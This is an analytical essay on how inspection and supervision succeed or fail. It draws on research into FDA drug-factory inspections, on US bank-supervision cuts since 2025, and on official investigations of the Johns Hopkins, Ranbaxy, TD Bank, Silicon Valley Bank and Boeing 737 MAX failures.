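Regulators can limit the problem without banning such moves. Federal law makes some senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they have overseen. An agency can also rotate staff between banks, which reduces familiarity and the value of any one relationship. In 2024 GAO criticised the FDIC for not requiring the case managers of large banks to rotate after a few years. The FDIC has since said it took steps to address GAO's findings where appropriate.

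### American bank supervision since 2025

Since 2025, American regulators have cut staff and limited what examiners should pursue as a matter of policy, whereas the thrifts of the 1980s lost their examiners as a side effect of an office move. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026) reports that the agency shrank by 20 percent in 2025, from over 6,300 employees to just over 5,000. Another 17 percent of its staff were eligible to retire in 2026. A new examiner takes three years to train, so the FDIC could not quickly rebuild its workforce if several banks got into trouble.

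The FDIC now examines most banks with $350 million to $3 billion in assets less often for consumer compliance. It also proposed fewer dedicated examiners for banks with $10 billion to $30 billion. It says it can still carry out every full examination the law requires, and that the cuts partly reflect the falling number of banks.

Federal Reserve Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman planned to cut the supervision division from nearly 500 authorised positions to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren warned in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that the cut would make large bank failures and bailouts more likely. The division belongs to the Fed's Board in Washington, and the 12 regional Reserve Banks have their own examiners, so the plan doesn't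 amount to a 30 percent cut in examiners. In October 2026 Bowman announced a reorganisation of supervision into five regions and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, as Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.

The regulators have also changed what examiners may demand. Examiners usually demand changes through a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to fix. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC finalised a joint rule in August 2026 that limits these findings, and Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) gives its effective date as November 2. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that examiners can make such a finding only for an actual violation of a banking law or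 for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to, or could put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. They can mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", but the bank decides whether to act on them and need not show them to its board.

The Fed has adopted similar principles. Bowman defended them as "not about narrowing our focus—it is about sharpening it" (Federal Reserve, 2025). In February she said that all examination programs would continue (Federal Reserve, 2026). Another Fed governor, Michael Barr, cautioned against narrowing oversight (Orrick, *Fed issues new supervisory principles*, 2025).

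There is a reasonable case for Bowman's approach. Examiners who spend time on missing documents have less time for dangerous loans, and the FDA's inspections of ethics boards show how easily inspectors end up checking minutes. But Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest that a weak risk department can look like a paperwork problem until the bank loses money. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General, examiners in the last crisis often identified weak risk management but waited to act until a bank's capital had declined, when it was often too late. A standard that requires evidence of likely financial harm could encourage the same delay, although the new rule allows examiners to consider foreseeable conditions.

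The Fed's instructions also leave more of the checking to the banks. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) tells examiners to rely on a bank's internal audit department to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem. Examiners may repeat the check only if internal audit is ineffective, doesn't exist or hasn't confirmed the fix. They may not test whether a fix lasts before closing the matter, but they can issue a new finding if it fails.

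A bank that identifies its own fault and promptly starts a reasonable repair will normally receive only an observation. Kaplow and Shavell analysed this kind of leniency for self-reporting. It could reveal more problems, but the cuts in staff and scope weaken a bank's reason to report them.

Guynn and Williams also ended routine "horizontal reviews" of the largest banks, in which supervisors examine the same issue at several banks at once. A review now goes ahead only if a senior official decides that its benefits outweigh its costs. Plosser and Santos used this kind of comparison to catch low-capital banks understating their risks, which an examiner who sees one bank at a time would have trouble detecting.

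## Inspection records of drug factories

The FDA publishes the results of its drug factory inspections from 2009 onwards and has given researchers older records, whereas bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential. The FDA's records cover thousands of factories, many inspected repeatedly, so researchers can test whether standards slip after an inspector leaves and whether it matters which inspector comes next.

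### How an inspection runs

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) describes three main kinds of visit: the FDA may inspect a factory before approving a drug to be made there, in response to a complaint or another sign of trouble, or as part of routine surveillance. The law used to require a surveillance inspection of every American factory at least every two years, but Congress replaced the fixed interval with a risk-based schedule in 2012, according to Schwartz's *CDER Publishes MAPP on Prioritizing CGMP Surveillance Inspections* (2018). The agency now uses a risk model to rank the more than 4,000 factories in its catalogue for inspection. RAPS's *FDA issues revised site selection model tying surveillance inspections to location* reports that a later revision of the model added the compliance record of the country where the factory is located.

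Investigators arriving at an American factory show their credentials and give the person in charge a written notice of inspection. FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2026) says they can inspect most types of records, including trade secrets, but generally not financial, sales, pricing or personnel data. An investigator can therefore find out that a batch failed a test, but may not learn how much money the company would have lost by throwing it away.

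Before leaving, the investigators list any objectionable conditions on Form 483. The company generally has 15 business days to respond. According to FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance*, the agency then reviews the evidence and the company's reply, and tries to classify the inspection within 90 days. The investigator proposes a classification, but FDA specialists who may not have visited the factory make the final decision.

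| Classification | Meaning | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | The factory's compliance is acceptable | None |
| Voluntary action indicated | The investigators found faults, but the company can correct them itself | The FDA leaves the repair to the company |
| Official action indicated | The factory's compliance is unacceptable | The FDA may withhold approval of new drugs made there and take further action |

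Further action can include a warning letter telling the company it has broken federal law. For a foreign factory, the FDA can issue an import alert to help stop its drugs at the border. If the violations continue, the Justice Department can prosecute, or ask a court to order drugs seized or the factory shut down. The FDA generally lifts an "official action" classification only after its own investigators have returned and verified the repairs. By contrast, the Federal Reserve now tells its examiners to rely on a bank's internal auditors to verify that problems have been fixed.

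The FDA also considers whether a penalty could cause a drug shortage. This concern has some basis. An FDA task force attributed 62 percent of the shortages between 2013 and 2017 to quality problems, and GAO found a link between bad inspection results and shortages. But Gies College of Business (2025) describes newer research by Wang, Anand and colleagues in which bad inspection results were followed by fewer shortages. Factories that fix their faults may be less likely to break down later.

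### What the records measure

The FDA says that more than 90 percent of inspections found acceptable compliance. That figure depends partly on which factories the agency visits, what its investigators notice and how severely it classifies the faults, so it is not the share of factories that follow the rules.

The pandemic showed how much inspection results can depend on which factories are chosen. Emily Cuddy and colleagues studied inspections from 2012 to 2022. According to The FDA Group's *New Study Finds FDA’s Inspection Pause May Have Compromised Drug Quality*, 14 percent of domestic inspections and 9 percent of foreign ones led to an "official action" classification in 2019, and both shares had doubled by 2021. Factories may have become careless while inspections were paused. But the FDA had also changed how it picked sites, and an agency that makes only its most urgent visits will find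 more trouble per visit. Suppose 400 of 4,000 factories have serious violations. If investigators never missed a violation, a thousand random visits would find about 100 of these factories, or 10 percent of those visited. If the agency could make only 300 visits but chose them well enough to find 60 violators, the share would rise to 20 percent without any change in the factories.

### How routines decay

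*Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) tracked drug factories around the world through successive FDA inspections. It examined whether factories keep following their quality routines, such as cleaning equipment and recording each step of production, when no inspector has come for a while. It is the closest thing to a direct measurement of drift away from such routines in a regulated industry.

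Their model relates the result of an inspection to the logarithm of the time since the previous one, so waiting two years instead of one makes as much difference as waiting four years instead of two. It also lets the effect of time vary with the previous result, since compliance might decline at a different rate after a warning than after a pass. In a later *Erratum*, the researchers corrected one of these estimates from −0.037 to 0.037. It applies to factories whose last inspection had called for voluntary action.

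Anand and colleagues found that factories' adherence tended to decay as time passed after an inspection, and that the next inspection halted the decay. The tendency was widespread, although factories differed significantly in how much they slipped. This pattern suggests that inspections had an effect. If they had none, a factory might still have gotten worse over the years, but the decline wouldn't have depended on when it was last inspected.

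Mergers also appeared to cause decay, whereas acquisitions appeared to halt it. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand suggests that a merger distracts staff with power struggles and the threat of layoffs, while an acquisition usually puts a weak company under a healthier one with better quality control. Companies with several factories had less decay than those with only one, according to the economist Richard Manning's commentary in the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014). Manning noted that the data couldn't support comparisons beyond the United States and Europe, although much drug production was moving to Asia.

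This decay fits Vaughan's account of people who stop noticing small departures from the rules. Anand blamed complacency, but a company calculating its chance of getting caught could produce the same pattern by relaxing after each visit and tidying up before the next one was due. The inspection results alone are not enough to distinguish between these motives.

Decay may not explain the whole pattern. A factory that makes mistakes at a constant rate may look worse after a longer gap because its records contain more mistakes for an investigator to find. The study will also understate decay if the FDA returns sooner to factories it distrusts, since short gaps will then go with bad results, and overstate it if the FDA leaves some badly run factories uninspected for years.

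Jeffrey Macher, John Mayo and Jack Nickerson also found that factories were more likely to fail an inspection after a longer gap. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between the most frequently inspected factories, so those differences may explain some of the pattern. However, their measure counts only "official action" results, so it misses a decline from a clean inspection to one with minor faults, where gradual decay would be expected to appear first. Both groups of researchers found worse results after longer gaps, but it is uncertain how much of the difference comes from decay inside the factory.

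### Strict and lenient investigators

*Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, 2011) mainly examines how much an inspection's result depends on the investigator. An earlier working paper, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, describes the data as 14,162 inspections of 3,753 factories by 783 investigators between 1990 and 2003. The researchers estimated the chance of an "official action" result while controlling for factors such as the kind of drug, the factory's complexity, its previous result and the reason for the visit.

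About 18 percent of the investigators who could be assessed differed significantly from the average one. On average, investigators in this group raised the chance of an "official action" result by 17 percentage points, and the strictest raised it by 44. A factory's result could therefore depend heavily on which investigator inspected it.

Recent practice made investigators stricter. Compared with an investigator who had done five inspections in the past year, one who had done ten was 20 percentage points more likely to report a serious violation, and one who had done fifteen was 24 points more likely. Inspections from the year before that had no similar effect, so investigators may forget what they don't practise. A training course on sterilisation raised the chance of reporting a serious violation by about 26 points, while a course on active ingredients lowered it by about 33.

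Macher and colleagues doubted that capture explained much of this. If investigators were going easy on companies that might hire them, it would be odd for a sterilisation course to make them stricter. Differences in knowledge seem a better explanation. But the study has no independent measure of which factories violated the rules, so it can't show whether strict investigators were catching more faults or raising more false alarms. The course on active ingredients may have taught investigators to ignore harmless deviations, or it may have made them too lenient.

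Inconsistency among investigators can discourage companies from improving their processes. Manufacturers and investigators both told the researchers that a factory could defend an old process by pointing out that an earlier investigator had accepted it. A new process has no such protection, so a company may keep a worse method rather than have an unfamiliar investigator judge its replacement.

GAO found that departures of FDA investigators had generally outpaced hiring since November 2021, leaving the agency with many relatively inexperienced investigators. Reasons for leaving included travel, pay, workload and poor training. In fiscal 2023 the FDA made 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections, 36 percent fewer than in fiscal 2019. With about 4,000 factories in the catalogue, that averages roughly one inspection per factory every four years, although the FDA uses a risk model to choose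 some for far more frequent inspection. In March 2025 the health department announced cuts of about 3,500 FDA jobs, but said they would not affect inspectors.

### When the inspector knows the factory

An inspector's experience of many factories and familiarity with one factory can have opposite effects. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) studied medical device factories, which the FDA also inspects. It used later product recalls to check whether the inspector had been right. Its model estimates a factory's recall hazard, roughly the chance of a recall in the next short period, and allows for repeated recalls.

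Bad inspection results reliably predicted later recalls, which is good evidence that inspectors detect real problems. The predictions became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning to the same factory. The recall hazard, meaning the rate of recalls over time, also rose with repeat visits, whatever the inspection result. It was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third.

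In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Siemsen suggests that a factory's managers may relax their standards once they know the investigator. Ball argues that recalls are a better test than counts of violations, because an inspector might report fewer violations when a factory has improved. Recalls are harder to manipulate, but companies still have some influence over them, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on the market.

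The 57 percent figure should be read with some caution. The study's *Online Appendices A and B* list 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits. In about 73 percent of the repeat visits, the investigator had also made the previous inspection. The FDA may have sent some of these investigators back because it was worried about the factory, in which case more recalls would follow even if familiarity did no harm.

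Restaurant inspections give some support to the familiarity explanation. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) found that a new inspector at a Florida restaurant reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after accounting for differences in strictness between inspectors. They attributed this mainly to inspectors paying closer attention on a first visit.

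Ball and colleagues recommend rotating investigators. The FDA's 2026 manual similarly advises supervisors to consider sending a different investigator, particularly after several clean inspections in a row or when managers have been uncooperative. Rotation is easier for an agency with hundreds of investigators and thousands of factories than for one that oversees a handful of companies, because every inspector at the latter will soon have met everyone at those companies.

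### Visits with and without warning

As of September 2023, 58 percent of the factories registered to make drugs for the American market were abroad. Emergo by UL's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections* explains that American sites have generally received no warning of inspections, while foreign sites have usually had several weeks' notice and a choice of dates. One exception in the United States is routine inspections of medical device makers, which the FDA must announce, usually at least five days ahead.

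Investigators give notice for practical reasons. They need visas and access to the site, foreign trips are expensive, and a visit is wasted if the factory isn't running or the right staff are away. But several weeks' notice also gives the factory time to repair equipment, fill in missing records or destroy incriminating ones.

The FDA tried short-notice and unannounced inspections in India in 2014, soon after the Ranbaxy fraud case. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the rate of serious findings rose by almost 60 percent, and that the FDA ended the pilot in 2015. The rate may have risen because manufacturers had less chance to hide violations before a visit. But the FDA also had new reasons to distrust Indian manufacturers, and more suspicious investigators might have found more violations even on announced visits.

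Later results from India are just as hard to interpret. An industry report described in Chemical Industry Digest's *Indian Pharmaceutical Production Units Excel in 2023 US Inspections* found that the share of inspections with an "official action" result fell from 26 percent in 2014 to 13 percent in 2023. Indian factories may have improved, but 2014 was the first year of the pilot, so that year's share may have been unusually high.

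Comparisons between countries have the same problem. An earlier GAO report found similar levels of deficiencies at domestic and foreign factories, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*. Macher and colleagues found that investigators were significantly more likely to report serious violations at domestic factories, and suspected that American investigators knew less about what was going on abroad. Advance notice could help explain why, if it lets foreign factories hide some of their faults. Similar levels of recorded deficiencies would then mean worse compliance abroad.

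Congress later told the FDA to pilot unannounced foreign inspections again. In January 2022 GAO reported that the agency had not finished designing the new pilots, and urged it to decide in advance what information it would need to judge them. RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China* reported that unannounced visits resumed in India that spring but remained on hold in China because of pandemic restrictions. In May 2025, *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* said that the agency would extend such visits beyond the two countries, and complained of a "double standard" in favour of foreign companies. The agency's 2026 manual still says that it usually announces foreign inspections.

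Randomly assigning factories to announced or unannounced inspections could show how much advance warning affects what inspectors find. If unannounced visits found serious violations at 20 percent of factories and announced visits at 10 percent, a study with about 200 factories in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is about 400 inspections, fewer than the number of foreign drug inspections the FDA makes in a single year.

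### What the quality unit adds between visits

If an investigator comes every few years, a factory's own quality unit has to catch almost everything that goes wrong between visits. The unit can reject any batch, but the FDA's records show little about how well it does this. A bad batch that the unit catches and destroys may never appear in an inspection result.

Inspection records show that many quality units have trouble following their own rules. RAPS's *The Top 15 Pharmaceutical Deficiencies* reports that in one year investigators cited factories 145 times because the quality unit's procedures were not in writing or staff did not fully follow them. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counts 184 of these citations in fiscal 2024, more than for any other deficiency. Such a citation can mean that the unit let bad drugs through or that it documented good work badly.

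Measuring a unit's effect would require similar factories without one, but every factory must have one. Comparing strong units with weak ones is also difficult, because companies that invest in a strong unit probably have better equipment and managers too. A lazy or dishonest unit could also get a better inspection result than a diligent one, because it records fewer faults for investigators to read.

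The decay study provides indirect evidence. Routines slip over the years even though quality units are at work the whole time, so the typical unit evidently doesn't prevent the decline by itself. How much faster routines would slip without a unit is unknown. The units may also get used to small departures from the rules along with everyone else.

Internal oversight seems more promising when it comes from outside the factory. That would explain why acquisition by a healthier company halts decay, and why companies with several factories have less of it. Braithwaite's visiting headquarters inspectors had the same advantage. Anand and colleagues recommend internal "renewals" such as mock inspections led by senior managers. The trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing reports that the factories with the best records had internal compliance checks and managers who enforced routines even under pressure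 to cut costs, but these factories may have been better run in every respect. A company with many factories could test whether mock inspections help by choosing at random which factories get one each year, then comparing their next FDA results.

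## Official investigations of five failures

Inspection records seldom show what people inside an organisation knew or whom they told. Prosecutors, legislators and agencies can demand emails and testimony after a disaster, and their findings help to distinguish three kinds of failure that look alike from outside. In a failure to detect, nobody notices the problem. In a failure to report upwards, someone notices, but the information doesn't reach anyone with the power to stop the work. In a failure to act, someone with that power knows about the problem but doesn't stop the work.

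The best remedy depends on which failure is worst. Suppose checkers detect 80 percent of violations and report half of those, and the people they tell correct a quarter of the reported violations. Then 10 percent of all violations get corrected (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25). Perfect detection would raise that to 12.5 percent, while doubling the share of reported violations that get corrected would raise it to 20 percent.

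### Johns Hopkins and the death of Ellen Roche

In 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. She inhaled hexamethonium, a chemical the FDA had never approved for inhalation, and died of lung damage. An ethics board at one of the university's hospitals had approved the study.

The board could have refused the study, but it lacked the information to see why it should. In a letter of July 19, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) found that the researchers and the board had both missed published evidence linking hexamethonium to lung damage, which a routine database search would have turned up. The board also hadn't obtained enough information about the chemical's purity or its safety when inhaled. The supplier had labeled the chemical for laboratory use only, but the board didn't learn this until Roche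 was in hospital.

The board could also have suspended the study once it began. The first volunteer to inhale the chemical had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The researchers didn't promptly report this. They exposed a second volunteer before the first one's symptoms had cleared, and Roche was the third volunteer to inhale the chemical.

Federal investigators spent three days at Hopkins and examined the files of more than 60 studies. They found that the university's boards never discussed most new studies at a meeting, although the rules required it. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. The investigators nevertheless described the board members as sincerely committed, and thought the medical school needed more than two boards for so much research. Their description fits overload and drift better than capture.

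The government also had some warning. In October 2000 the same office had told Hopkins that its periodic reviews of ongoing studies must be substantive, and nine months later they still weren't. Stronger action then might not have saved Roche, because her study went wrong at the initial review.

The office then suspended nearly all of Hopkins's federally funded research on people, which affected 2,400 studies and at least 15,000 participants, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death* reported that the university called the suspension "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous". Most studies resumed within days, after Hopkins submitted a plan to correct the problems. Hopkins had to give a proper full review to every study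 that needed one, add review boards and train their members. It sent monthly progress reports, and the Office for Human Research Protections returned in June 2002 to check.

Hopkins's own inquiry was fairly candid. Its leader apparently also chaired another of the university's ethics boards, but according to *Consent form blamed in fatality at Johns Hopkins* (2001), the inquiry concluded that the board that approved the consent form should not have done so. People at Hopkins could recognise a bad review when they looked closely, but they did so only after a death.

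### Ranbaxy's false records

Katherine Eban's *Bottle of Lies* describes data fraud at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. In 2004, the company's head of research asked an employee, Dinesh Thakur, to check the data it had sent to regulators around the world. Thakur found fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. The head of research presented the findings to a committee of the board, which didn't correct the problem, and both men left the company. Ranbaxy later admitted that outside consultants had also told it about manufacturing violations in 2003 and 2005.

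The quality unit's power to reject batches was little use at Ranbaxy, which falsified the evidence. Manufacturers find out how long a drug lasts by storing samples and testing them several months apart. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests within days of each other, or on the same day, and gave the FDA false dates. Get Nick Law's *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations* reports that the company also sold an acne drug for 13 months after it had failed such a test. Unlike the supervisors in Tirole's model, people at Ranbaxy could forge evidence, and an inspector who mainly reads records is easy to fool with forgeries.

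Thakur wrote to the FDA in August 2005. Its investigators visited a Ranbaxy factory early the next year, and the agency sent a warning letter in June 2006. It didn't issue an import alert against the company's products until 2008 (Gaffney, 2013, *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever*). The state took about three years to block the drugs after an insider told it what to look for.

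In 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a court order governing its future conduct, and in May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Ranbaxy said that the conduct was several years old and that its current managers had cooperated. But the large penalty and new managers had evidently not corrected practices in every laboratory. In January 2014 the FDA blocked products from another Ranbaxy factory, where staff had retested failed materials until they got acceptable results and had not reported the failures.

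### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, had the compliance officer, written policies and internal audits that the Bank Secrecy Act requires. But the statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), which the bank accepted as true, shows that its software did not check 92 percent of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. These transactions were worth about $18.3 trillion and included most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, a common electronic payment system. People at almost every level of the bank knew about the problem.

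After a risk assessment in 2012, compliance staff proposed monitoring those transfers, but an executive rejected the proposal. Others proposed it again in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 the department's lead technologist told a colleague that criminals would consider the bank an "easy target".

The American compliance officer had limited power to fix this. The global head of anti-money-laundering had to approve the officer's budget and every new hire, and the officer believed someone else was responsible for the monitoring technology. Senior executives expected each department's budget to stay flat. Spending on the American program was lower in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26 percent. The officer and the global head both boasted in their self-assessments of keeping to the flat budget, so they evidently expected their superiors to value it.

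Branch employees could see some of the results. Da Ying Sze laundered more than $470 million through the bank, sometimes depositing over $1 million in cash in a day, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Some employees reported him to the compliance department. But the team handling these reports was understaffed, and in August 2020 a manager let it tell branches to stop sending repeat reports on the same customers. Several employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with the activity. The compliance officer also received regular reports that singled out Sze's network, but didn't read them carefully, wrongly assuming that other executives were getting them too.

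The OCC and FinCEN fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013, and in 2015 the OCC told it to monitor high-risk customers more closely. Managers shelved the project to do this in 2016 and again in 2017, but told examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was in development. In 2021 they told examiners that the bank was monitoring Zelle, a person-to-person payment service. The bank's rules flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days, but Zelle activity was limited to $10,000 in 30 days. Examiners would probably have become suspicious if they had asked how many alerts the rules had produced, and not just whether the bank had rules.

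In October 2024 TD Bank and its American parent pleaded guilty and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion to the Justice Department, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Penalties from all agencies came to about $3 billion, and regulators limited the bank's growth, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea*. The bank also had to accept an outside monitor for three years. It proposes candidates and prosecutors can reject them, so the monitor is partly a hired auditor and partly an assigned evaluator. To discourage leniency, the agreement bars the bank from employing the monitor for at least three years after the monitorship ends.

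TD received a 20 percent discount on its penalty for cooperating, but none for voluntary disclosure, because it hadn't come forward on its own. Even during the investigation, it failed to tell prosecutors about the gap in its monitoring. The prospect of a discount apparently doesn't persuade a company to report its own violations when it has gone years without a serious penalty.

### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

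Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover fully. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew over $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed it.

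The bank's managers had seen signs of both dangers. Its own tests in 2022 showed that it could run short of cash under stress, and by the end of August the projected 30-day shortfall was about $18 billion. In October the managers changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the cash the test called for by about $13 billion without making the bank any safer. They had made a similar change to their measure of interest-rate risk in April, after the bank had exceeded its own limit on that risk for years. The board's risk committee heard about those breaches, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its 2023 review of the failure, found no evidence that the full board did.

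The bank's internal oversight was weak when the bank most needed it. Federal examiners concluded in May 2022 that internal audit didn't challenge management enough. The chief risk officer had left in April, after examiners and the bank agreed that the officer lacked the necessary experience, and the bank didn't find a replacement until December. According to National Mortgage News' *Senate report*, Senate investigators found that the bank's hired auditor, KPMG, kept approving the accounts although it knew that internal audit was weak.

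In November 2021 a new team of federal examiners found basic flaws in how the bank planned for a shortage of cash, and considered lowering its governance rating. The team and its superiors decided to wait for more evidence, partly because the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only months earlier. The Fed lowered the rating in August 2022. The downgrade created a presumption that the Fed would take enforcement action, but the agreement was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months later.

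Fed employees told the reviewers that their leaders had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, although no formal policy required this. The officials who oversaw them didn't correct the delay either. According to the Federal Reserve, staff at its Board in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. The same staff took part in decisions about large banks, so they were partly rating their own work.

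Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) gives a different diagnosis, that examiners had the tools they needed but focused on the wrong things. The Fed's list of problems partly supports this. Of the 31 findings still open when the bank failed, 13 were about computer systems and data, six about the supply of cash and only one about interest rates. But the findings about cash were correct and 16 months old. Better priorities would have helped with interest rates, but the cash problem mainly needed a more forceful response.

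Officials still disagree about the lesson of SVB's failure. In its 2023 review, the Fed partly blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018. On its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* page, the Fed now describes that review as an internal effort with limited time and scope. Fed Vice Chair Bowman hired a consultancy to investigate again and announced its initial findings in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*, she said that supervisors knew of the major weaknesses at least nine months before the failure but didn't act appropriately.

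Campbell (2026) reports in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the new findings add little so far, since they mainly reassess three earlier government reviews. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, critics suggested that the consultancy's review might be meant to shift blame away from deregulation. Bowman has cited the review to support her reorganisation of bank supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*. The same evidence that supervisors failed to act can therefore support calls for either more forceful or narrower supervision.

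### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to confirm that a new aircraft design is safe, but it lets employees of some manufacturers do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had around 45 staff. Boeing paid the employees, who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests when they checked their own company's designs.

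Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered a system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the aircraft in September 2020, after investigating for about 18 months. The committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew of the test result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

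In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures fit Tirole's account of why checkers stay silent.

In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots would need. The two employees had learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the officials believed, but didn't tell them. The FAA therefore left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and airlines' manuals didn't mention it. A jury later acquitted one of the two employees of fraud.

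Direct access didn't always make the FAA act. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, including a dispute over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries already had.

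#### Withdrawing and restoring Boeing's powers

Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who act for it, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The FAA also can't delegate the approval of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. This last change addresses the MCAS failure most directly.

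The FAA also took back Boeing's power to certify individual new aircraft as airworthy before delivery, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA then limited production of the model to 38 a month.

The FAA then began to loosen its control. In mid-2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority for three years, and from late September Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch more of the production process. In October it raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month. Boeing kept most of its delegated authority throughout. The power that the FAA withdrew and partly restored, issuing airworthiness certificates, concerned faults in how individual aircraft were built. An inspector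 who compared each finished MAX with its approved design would not have caught the danger of MCAS, which was part of that design.

### Where each safeguard broke down

All five cases include some failure to detect, to report and to act, although not in equal measure.

| Case | Failure to detect | Failure to report upwards | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | The ethics board and researchers missed published evidence of danger | Researchers didn't promptly report the first volunteer's symptoms | Hopkins didn't fix its reviews after a federal warning |
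| Ranbaxy | The FDA didn't discover the fabricated data before an insider wrote to it | The company gave the FDA false test dates | The board left the problem in place, and the FDA took about three years to block the drugs |
| TD Bank | Software ignored 92 percent of transactions | Managers gave examiners false comfort, and a team told branches to stop sending repeat reports | Executives kept the budget flat despite repeated warnings |
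| Silicon Valley Bank | Examiners underestimated the danger from large deposits and rising interest rates | The full board apparently didn't hear that the bank was breaching a risk limit | The Fed delayed a downgrade and hadn't finished its enforcement agreement |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA didn't know how MCAS had changed | Employees acting for the FAA didn't pass on the simulator result | The FAA let the aircraft fly after the first crash |

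Internal checkers mostly had better information than the state. At Ranbaxy, TD Bank and Boeing, employees recognised a serious problem years before the government forced a correction, but they lacked the power to fix it or had reasons to keep quiet. The main exception is Hopkins, where the internal body had a veto but used it badly because it had hardly examined the study. Giving TD's compliance officer a veto and giving the Hopkins board more time would address different problems.

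State officials had more power but often lacked the information or the willingness to use it. More inspectors might have caught Ranbaxy earlier. At Silicon Valley Bank, they could easily have added more findings without changing the outcome. A deadline might have helped more, such as a rule that a bank can't grow until it has fixed certain problems.

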